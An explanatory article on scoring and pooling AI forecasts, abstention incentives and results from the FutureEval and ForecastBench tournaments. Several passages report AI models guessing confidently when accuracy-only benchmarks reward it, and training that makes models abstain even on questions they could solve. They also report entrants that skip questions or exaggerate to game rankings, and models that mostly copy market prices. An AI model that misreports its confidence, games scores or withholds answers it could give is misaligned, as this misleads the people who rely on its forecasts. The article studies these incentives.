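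The theorem depends on a demanding definition, under which honesty has to be the best choice by every probability the forecaster considers possible. Singh and colleagues relax it by having the overseer announce how it will turn a range into a decision, for example by using the average or the worst case. But if the overseer always uses the midpoint, a forecaster gains nothing by reporting 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.5. They therefore have the overseer announce only the odds of using each rule, then draw one at random after receiving the report. Since any point in the range might then count, the forecaster does best to report both ends honestly. This works only if the forecaster also uses the drawn rule to settle its own uncertainty, and a language model may not do so just because the prompt asks it to.

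### Whether answering is worth it

A proper score gives a forecaster that answers a reason to be honest, but it may not give it a reason to answer. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied experts who care what the overseer does with their forecasts. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If he expects fine weather but thinks the mayor will rent the hall if she gets no forecast, he may prefer to say nothing.

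Boutilier gives two conditions on the payment. Weak participation requires that an honest expert never expects to lose money from the payment. That doesn't solve the mayor's problem, because a small positive payment may be worth less to the forecaster than the rental. Strong participation requires that an honest expert expects to do at least as well by forecasting as under any decision the overseer might make without the forecast. If the rental is worth 10 to the forecaster, an honest forecast of fine weather may have to earn him as much as 10. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts whose interests match the overseer's or are small. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably training that discourages certain topics, which may keep it silent even when answering would get a better score.

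Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that a proper score may reward research too little to justify the effort, and an option to abstain can make this worse. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 and a search would move its belief to either 0.2 or 0.8. If it has to answer, the search lowers its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. If it can abstain for a penalty of 0.20, the gain is only 0.04, and with a penalty of 0.16 the gain is zero.

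Risk aversion affects both whether a forecaster answers and what probability they report. Liu and Saona consider an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and is paid 100 × (1 − Brier score). Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer. For a less cautious analyst, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 in the paper's exponential utility function, the best report is about 0.68, which is worth as much to the analyst as a certain 79.5. If the overseer also offers 80 for abstaining, this analyst abstains, while one who cares only about the average payment reports 0.75.

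Overseers who know how cautious a forecaster is can adjust the payments to restore honest reporting. If they don't know, fixed payments can achieve very little. Liu and Saona show that, apart from reports of certainty, the only rules that work for every degree of caution either pay the same whatever the report, or pay one amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. These rules reveal at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. Overseers can avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

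### Four ways to ask

An overseer can require a probability from each model, let models flag a probability as low-confidence, accept an interval, or let models abstain for a penalty. The table shows each design applied to the panel's forecasts for B, assuming that Model 3 is unsure and its best single estimate is 0.65.

| Design | Replies from Models 1, 2 and 3 | Panel's average for B |
|---|---|---|
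| Forced number | 0.40, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Number with a flag | 0.40, 0.20, 0.65 (low confidence) | 0.42, or 0.30 without Model 3 |
| Interval | 0.40, 0.20, 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Abstention at a charge of 0.17 | none, 0.20, none | 0.20 from the only answer |

Requiring every model to give a probability gives every pooling method the inputs it needs, and the overseer can project or reweight the forecasts later. But the overseer cannot tell an informed 0.5 from a guess.

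The flag keeps that difference without removing any numbers, and an overseer who finds the flags useless can ignore them. The result on vague beliefs suggests that no score based on the outcome alone will make a model flag honestly. But the overseer can learn what the flags mean by comparing a model's Brier scores on flagged and unflagged questions, and give flagged forecasts less weight if they score worse.

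Intervals show how unsure a model is and can still be averaged. But they are harder to score, and ordinary CAP needs single numbers, so the overseer would have to choose a point in each interval or use a rule like Pettigrew's that measures distance to a set.

Paid abstention preserves the least information for pooling. The two silent models' beliefs must lie between 0.22 and 0.78, so the average of all three beliefs is between 0.21 and 0.59. Ignoring the abstentions gives 0.20, which is lower than any average consistent with the models' behaviour. This design makes more sense when the overseer will act on one model's answer alone, or when a person has to check every answer, since the charge for abstaining can then reflect the harm a poor answer would do. In a panel, a forecast of 0.40 that isn't worth acting on alone can still improve the average.

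## How the option to abstain changes what forecasters do

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.17, a forecaster that calculates perfectly abstains whenever it believes the probability is between 0.22 and 0.78. An AI model will do the same only if the penalty can affect its behaviour.

Training is the most direct way for a scoring rule to change how often a model abstains. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If wrong answers lose points and abstentions do not, abstentions should become more common. Scoring also influences models less directly, through selection. Developers build many versions of a model and keep those that do well on benchmarks, so a benchmark's scoring has an effect even if nobody trains on it. The overseer can also state the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. An overseer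 who buys access to finished models can usually use only the prompt.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that selecting models for accuracy pushes them towards guessing. Of the ten evaluations they examined from popular leaderboards, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave little. Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

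| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt stated no rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt forbade abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points. So roughly one in eleven of its withheld guesses would have been correct, and its abstentions were a good guide to what it didn't know.

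Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the scoring rule next to each question. They tested it on four frontier models of the time, offering partial credit for abstaining. The table gives the average score when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. In the last column, the model also answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
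|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and with one exception, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose. But they didn't abstain enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, while a model that never answered would have scored zero.

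A developer who chose versions by accuracy would also drop the check, even though it is a useful habit. When no rule was stated, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Wording and payoffs in the prompt

A model may abstain more after reading a rule because it follows the rule, or only because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon separated these two causes by testing four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training. Each of the 12 saved versions was given 500 short factual questions at several thresholds, with and without a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

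| Average abstention | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Without the line, some checkpoints declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. No fixed belief could justify a checkpoint's decisions on up to 40% of its items.

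The flat 92% could still be a consistent policy if the models believed that almost all their answers were more likely wrong than right, but that belief would be much too pessimistic. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used graded questions to convert the reply into a probability, and applied the threshold outside the model. With a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

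Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem either. When Moon's prompt included the probability that an answer was correct and asked only whether to give it, the checkpoints' decisions barely changed with the threshold. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold in that test, but hardly at all when they had to judge their own answers. The frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested responded more, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

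In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which let them count the errors it had avoided and the right answers it had withheld. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on a set of factual questions. The fourth column, which is not from the paper, gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

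| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 made almost no difference. The reward for abstaining mattered much more, but even when abstaining earned 40 times the reward for a right answer, the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers. It seems to have used the payoffs as a rough guide to how cautious to be, without calculating its best choice from them.

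A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain affected models very differently. Without it, all three models answered at least 96% of the questions. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, GPT-5 mini 29% and the small Llama-3-8B 0.2%. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence figure alongside the answer from their full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer who wants probabilities, since asking for a number may itself keep a model from abstaining too often.

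### Training models to abstain

Rewards during training can have a much larger effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The models received 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained | Qwen 4B right | Qwen 4B wrong |
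|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 60% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 56% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 48% | 10% |

Qwen became more selective as the reward rose, and at the highest reward about 82% of its answers were right. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but sampling error does not explain why Granite stopped answering.

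On open-ended mathematics, the same kind of training did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so there was almost never an abstention to reward. To address this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. It then abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%, compared with 46% before any training.

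*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can lead a model to abstain on every question, even when it could gain points by answering many of them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The model is right 90% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on a hard half. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on an easy question and 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on a hard one, so answering everything averages −0.6. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.3. But answering less often on every question also raises the average from −0.6 towards zero. If the decision to answer depends on an internal signal shared by all the questions, learning to abstain on the hard half also makes the model abstain more on the easy half.

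Che and colleagues show why easy questions pull the model back towards answering less strongly as it abstains more. If the model answers with probability s, the strength of each training adjustment is proportional to s(1 − s). This is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but about 0.01 when s is 0.01, because a model that almost never answers produces almost no answers to learn from. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the pull of that penalty shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs towards zero, so the training record looks like steady progress.

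In experiments by Che and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to answer again. In the kinds of model they analysed theoretically, this collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal, and the model is able to abstain.

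Training can also fail to reflect the size of the penalty. A common method rescales the scores within each group of replies to the same question. If only one reply in the group is an answer, the rescaling keeps the sign of its score but erases the size. A penalty of 4.5, which should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 50%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes the reverse case, in which every reply in the group is an answer. Under its scoring rule, raising the threshold lowers the score of every answer by the same amount, right or wrong. The comparison between the replies in such a group doesn't change, so the threshold has no effect on the training.

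That may be one reason reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B gave inconclusive results in the same study. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points, and by 2.2 points in a control whose training reward ignored the threshold. A separate copy of the model, trained only to judge whether an answer was correct, did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, it raised coverage on one set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it still scored worse than never answering.

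Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation. The model must report its confidence on every question and is trained on those reports with a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score. The threshold is applied only afterwards. The model therefore learns from every question and can't settle into always abstaining. In effect, every model must give a forecast, and the overseer decides whether to use it. The threshold still needs good calibration. When Moon calibrated the outside threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at 0.75, it did worse than never answering.

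### Facts and forecasts

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and the results could differ for forecasts. A guess at an obscure fact may have almost no chance of being right, but the better guess on a yes-or-no forecast always has at least an even chance by the forecaster's own estimate. A confidence threshold of 0.5 therefore never gives a forecaster reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question, while a threshold of 0.75 would make an honest forecaster abstain on every event it considers moderately uncertain. Training a model to abstain when unsure could also suppress well-informed forecasts of 0.5, which an overseer could use to judge how uncertain the event is.

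The conditions for collapse may be easier to meet in forecasting. A model scores better by always abstaining than by always answering if its average Brier score is higher than the penalty for abstaining. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on next-day stock returns scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so with a penalty of 0.16, always abstaining would have beaten all of them. The sensitivity to wording probably carries over too, since a single prompt accounted for many of the refusals in the study of forecasting prompts mentioned earlier.

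### Choosing questions

Tournament forecasters, including developers who enter AI models, can usually choose which questions to answer. Comparing their average Brier scores is therefore unfair, because some questions are much harder than others. A peer score corrects for this by comparing forecasters on the same question. With Brier scores, where lower is better, a forecaster's peer score is the average score of the other forecasters minus the forecaster's own. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces this comparison to a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak.

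If A happens, the three-model panel's Brier scores are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04. Model 1's peer score is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 − 0.09 = 0.01, Model 2's is −0.095 and Model 3's is 0.085. The three peer scores always sum to zero. A forecaster can't change the others' Brier scores, so it still does best by reporting its true belief.

Skipping a question normally earns a peer score of zero, so a forecaster gains by answering only if it scores better than the others' average. If it believes p and would not revise that belief in light of the others' forecasts q, its expected peer score is the average of (p − q)², which is never negative. A forecaster who trusts its own judgment therefore never expects to lose by answering. Only one who suspects that the others know more has a reason to skip.

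The way a tournament adds up peer scores can give good forecasters a reason to skip questions as well. For example, on a scale multiplied by 100, a forecaster might expect +20 on each of 50 questions in its own field and +5 on each of 200 others.

| Questions answered | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| All 250 | 8 | 2,000 |

Ranking by average score can reward a forecaster for skipping questions on which it would have beaten the others. Ranking by total score removes that reward but favours whoever has time to answer the most questions. A forecaster who expects to score +3 per question and answers 700 questions would collect about 2,100 points, and can finish ahead of one with a higher average who answers fewer.

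Neither ranking gives a forecaster a reason to answer a question on which it expects to do worse than the others, even when the overseer would benefit from its forecast. Suppose two similar models each have a mean squared error of 0.04 against the true probabilities, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. The error of their average is 0.036. A third model has a larger error, 0.06, but its errors are independent of theirs, and adding it lowers the error of the average to 0.023. Its expected peer score is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so it does better in the tournament by abstaining, although its forecasts would remove more than a third of the pool's error.

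The overseer could instead pay each model for the improvement it makes to the pool. In this example, the third model would earn about 0.013 per question and the other two about 0.002 each. But this payment encourages models to exaggerate, because a model maximizes its expected payment by moving the pool's forecast to its own belief. If Models 1 and 2 give A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, Model 3 would need to report 1.10 to bring the average up to its belief of 0.80, so it would report 1. The improvement is more useful for choosing models for the panel, provided nobody rewards the models for it. A finished model will not change its answers because of a score it never receives, but a developer who enters models in a tournament can program them to skip questions or exaggerate.

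### Betting on one's own forecast

Wagering lets forecasters participate to varying degrees. Each reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and those with worse scores lose stakes to those with better ones. In one simple version, a forecaster wins its stake multiplied by the difference between the stake-weighted average Brier score and its own. Suppose Model 1 stakes 10 on its forecast of 0.40 for B, Model 2 stakes 5 on 0.20, and Model 3 stakes nothing. If B does not happen, the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, the weighted average is 0.12, and Model 1 loses 0.40 to Model 2. If B happens, Model 2 loses 0.93 to Model 1. The overseer can also use the stakes as weights in a linear pool, which gives B a probability of 0.33.

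When forecasters choose how much to stake on their forecasts, abstaining means staking zero, and a doubtful forecaster can still contribute by staking a little. But forecasters must decide how much the others know. Witkowski and colleagues point out that wagering models assume forecasters agree to disagree, each taking the others' reports as fixed. If the others' behaviour carries information, some schemes reward dishonest reports.

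The simple version above has this flaw when the stakes are informative. Suppose a model believes 0.5 and stakes 1, and expects the others to stake 3 in total if the event is going to happen and 1 if it isn't. Because its own score is part of the weighted average, each extra point of score adds only 3/4 of a point to its winnings if the event happens and 1/2 if it doesn't. It then does best by reporting 0.6. Models that learned from much the same text have good reason to think that the others' stakes are informative, so assuming uninformative stakes is a weak point for an AI panel.

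### Competing for a single prize

Many contests reward only the winner. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they instead report a probability above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle described doing something similar. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

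Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + its peer score),

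where the peer score comes from Brier scores as above. If A happens, the panel's chances are 34%, 30% and 36%. In the two-person example, the honest report of 0.8 gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance of the prize by its own estimate, and exaggerating to 0.95 lowers this to 49.4%.

The lottery also changes the incentive to skip. A peer score can't fall below −1, so a forecaster's chance of winning can't fall below zero. If skipping a question means losing one's place in its lottery, answering is always at least as good, even for a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others. When a skipped question instead counts as a peer score of zero, that forecaster does better by skipping.

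However, luck decides much of the result. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of ten wins at most 20% of the time. When there are several questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be very large. If two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.01, the better one needs about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning. With a difference of 0.10, about 270 are enough. Honest reporting in this version also requires that what a forecaster learns about one question doesn't change its beliefs about the others. Linked questions such as A, B and "A and B" break that condition.

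Exaggeration does not always hurt the pool. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, for much the same reason that extremizing can help. But an overseer can extremize honest forecasts by an amount fitted to past results, whereas with exaggerated forecasts the overseer has to guess how much each forecaster exaggerated.

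## What forecasting tournaments show about pooling and skipped questions

Most of the evidence on how well pooled AI forecasts predict real events comes from tournaments, whose organisers have to decide what happens when an entrant leaves a question blank. In FutureEval, one of the two main tournaments for AI systems, the forecasting platform Metaculus leaves the missing forecast out of the pool and gives the entrant no points for that question. In ForecastBench, the other main tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute substitutes a number for the missing forecast and scores it.

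### Ten professionals against 173 bots

The spring 2026 round of FutureEval had 173 bots, or automated forecasters, and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so bots couldn't copy them.

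Metaculus treated each side as a team and, on yes-or-no questions, took the median of its members' forecasts. On multiple-choice questions it normalised the medians so that they summed to one. Three medians of 0.3, for example, would each become one third. On questions about quantities it averaged the members' probability distributions. If a member skipped a question, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the members who had answered.

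Metaculus formed its bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the teams on the other 99 questions. Luck on those 99 questions therefore could not help a bot get onto the team. Aitchison and colleagues' best team of models was not chosen on separate questions in this way.

The comparison uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 0.80 and the bots gave it 0.79, the bots score −1.26. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score for every round with professionals.

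| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20.03 by giving roughly 0.65 to an outcome that the professionals gave 0.80. The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better than the professionals or clearly worse. Metaculus has chosen the bot team the same way since early 2025, so the improvement from 2025 to 2026 probably came from better bots rather than better pooling.

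The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Under a logarithmic score, a large margin usually means the losing team gave the actual outcome a low probability. The bots trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.47 on questions about quantities. Metaculus averaged the forecasts only for the questions about quantities and took medians for the rest, but there were just 21 questions about quantities, too few to show that averaging helped.

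### Larger teams of bots do worse

Metaculus also varied the number of bots on the team. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The pattern repeated in the summer round, where a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The drop in score among the largest teams is much better established than the gain from small teams. The scores of the top bot and the small teams differ by about 2.5 points, less than the uncertainty in either score. The top bots also already pool forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring round, combines several runs, and nostreambot, the best open-source entry, takes the median of several companies' models. A team of ten such bots pools forecasts a second time, so it has less to gain.

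Human crowds seem to behave differently. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 Metaculus analysis in which the whole crowd consistently beat teams of the best 5 to 30 forecasters. One reason may be that bots' errors vary less than people's. Metaculus's own bots, which made up over a third of the spring field, all used the same prompt. Of the outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Taking the median protects a team against a few bad forecasts, but not against a mistake that most of its forecasts share.

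Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement each other, instead of adding bots in order of rank. The developer of nostreambot had already included Grok because its errors correlated weakly with the other models' errors. Grok 4 stayed in Aitchison and colleagues' best team for a similar reason.

### Skipped questions in FutureEval

Few of the leading bots answered every question. GreeneiBot2 answered 288 of the 297 questions, and Preseen-Chestnut, which came fifth, answered 228. In a separate ranking, Metaculus's own bots answered an average of 307 of 327 questions. Their prompt required a percentage and offered no way to decline, so most of their missing answers were probably technical failures rather than abstentions.

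Leaving a member out barely changes the median of a large team, because the median doesn't depend on how far an unusual forecast lies from the others. The median of ten forecasts is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth, and removing one forecast moves it to one of those two. In the example of the accident at a plant, the median of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20 is 0.03, and without the third model it is 0.025. The overseer would not order the inspection in either case. Losing the third model's warning doesn't change the decision, but only because the warning has too little effect on the median to prompt an inspection even when the model gives it.

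Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, which here are based on logarithmic scores rather than Brier scores. Two pairs of bots from the top ten show how much coverage matters.

| Bot | Questions answered | Average peer score | Sum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.25 | 5,293 | 2 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.26 | 4,162 | 5 |
| manticAI | 293 | 16.01 | 4,690 | 4 |
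| CumulativeBot | 246 | 16.03 | 3,942 | 8 |

Two other bots, winstonBot and futuresearch, had averages that would have put them in the top five. But winstonBot answered 137 questions and came 21st, and futuresearch answered 51 and came 41st. To match the winner's total on 51 questions, futuresearch would have needed an average of about 107. Metaculus uses the sum because a high average on a few questions may be luck, and because the sum encourages bots to answer more. It divides tournament prize money on the same principle.

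When peer scores are summed, a bot whose expected score on a question is negative still does better by skipping it, so the pool can lose a weak forecaster whose errors are independent.

### What a blank costs on ForecastBench

ForecastBench releases questions every two weeks. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe a set of 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated from datasets such as stock prices. Entrants have one day to submit their forecasts.

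In the original design, Karger and colleagues required models to answer every question and treated a missing forecast as the model's error. They filled gaps in dataset questions with 0.5. For market questions, they used the crowd's forecast on the day the forecasts were due, so that entrants would not gain an advantage by collecting prices from market websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that a model now needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard, and that 0.5 replaces its missing forecasts. The institute may have changed the rule after 2024.

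The choice of stand-in for a skipped forecast matters because most models forecast market questions less accurately than the market does. Under the 2024 rule, such a model would usually have scored better by leaving those questions blank. Under the rule Dominus describes, each blank is scored as 0.25. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.08 left 5% of market questions blank, its average would rise by 0.0085, half the margin by which superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench.

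Entrants also answer different questions because they join in different rounds. To account for this, ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. Suppose the market gives an event a probability of 0.90 and it doesn't happen. The market scores 0.81 and a forecaster who said 0.80 scores 0.64, which counts as 0.17 better than the market. If the market gives another event 0.05 and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.10 scores 0.01, but this counts as 0.0075 worse than the market.

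Dataset questions have no market, so the institute fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. A question counts as hard if forecasters did worse on it than their other results predict. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

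The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that entries did best relative to the market when its price was near 0.5. Their score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the questions with the least and most certain prices, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. An entrant free to choose its questions could therefore improve its adjusted score by answering only those on which the market was unsure. A 95% coverage requirement mostly prevents this. The superforecasters answered a different mix of questions from the AI systems, but Dominus estimates that this changed their score by only 0.0006.

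The published scores are also hard to compare over time. ForecastBench converts the adjusted score into an index in which higher is better, and the conversion depends on how hard the current questions are. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in April 2026 superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that the index is not a strictly proper score but maintains that this doesn't affect the ranking.

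### Superforecasters, AI systems and the market price

Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that a pool of 12 language models rivalled human forecasters, although Karger and colleagues note that this tournament had few questions. In the first ForecastBench results, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's median 0.121 and the best model 0.122. Karger and colleagues also pooled nine forecasts, from three models with three prompts each, in three ways. None of the pools reached the top ten. Eight of the top ten entries were from models, and seven of those had seen the market price. For the models of the time, seeing the price seems to have helped more than pooling.

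The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for information and collects forecasts from several models. A language model acting as supervisor then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Alur and colleagues found that such a supervisor made their forecasts worse unless it searched for new evidence. ForecastBench scored only Cassi's complete system, so the result doesn't show whether the supervisor helps.

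The test behind the announcement gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, so it could not rule out that Cassi and the human forecasters were equally accurate. The human forecast for each question was the median of about eight forecasts, all from July 2024. AI systems have since answered other questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute warns grows less reliable with time.

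Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to this frozen baseline in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The reply also says the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. That is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions in the second half of the nine-day study. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

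Dominus compared the same leaderboard's entries with the market instead of with superforecasters. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Chance cannot explain why so many entries did worse, but the lack of entries that did better is weaker evidence because the correction makes it very hard for any single entry to show that it beat the market. The superforecasters, with only 57 resolved market questions, did not do significantly better than the market either.

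Without the correction, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market, by 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score. Dominus considers it fair to drop the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for ranking highly on much the same questions.

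The test also used a slightly better price than the one entrants saw. The question sets showed a price about ten days old, while the scoring used the price on the day forecasts were due. On 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. An entry that lost narrowly to the newer price may therefore have matched the older one. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price.

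### When a panel copies the market

Some models submit the market price almost unchanged. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus reports that 67% of the forecasts from one leading anonymous entry were within half a percentage point of the price. This doesn't prove copying, because about half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and independent forecasters would also agree on many of those.

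An experiment with the institute's own models gives clearer evidence of how much they depend on the price. Each model answered the same questions with and without it. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that a constant forecast of 0.5 scores. With the price it was 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models' adjustments therefore made their forecasts slightly less accurate, on average, than the price itself.

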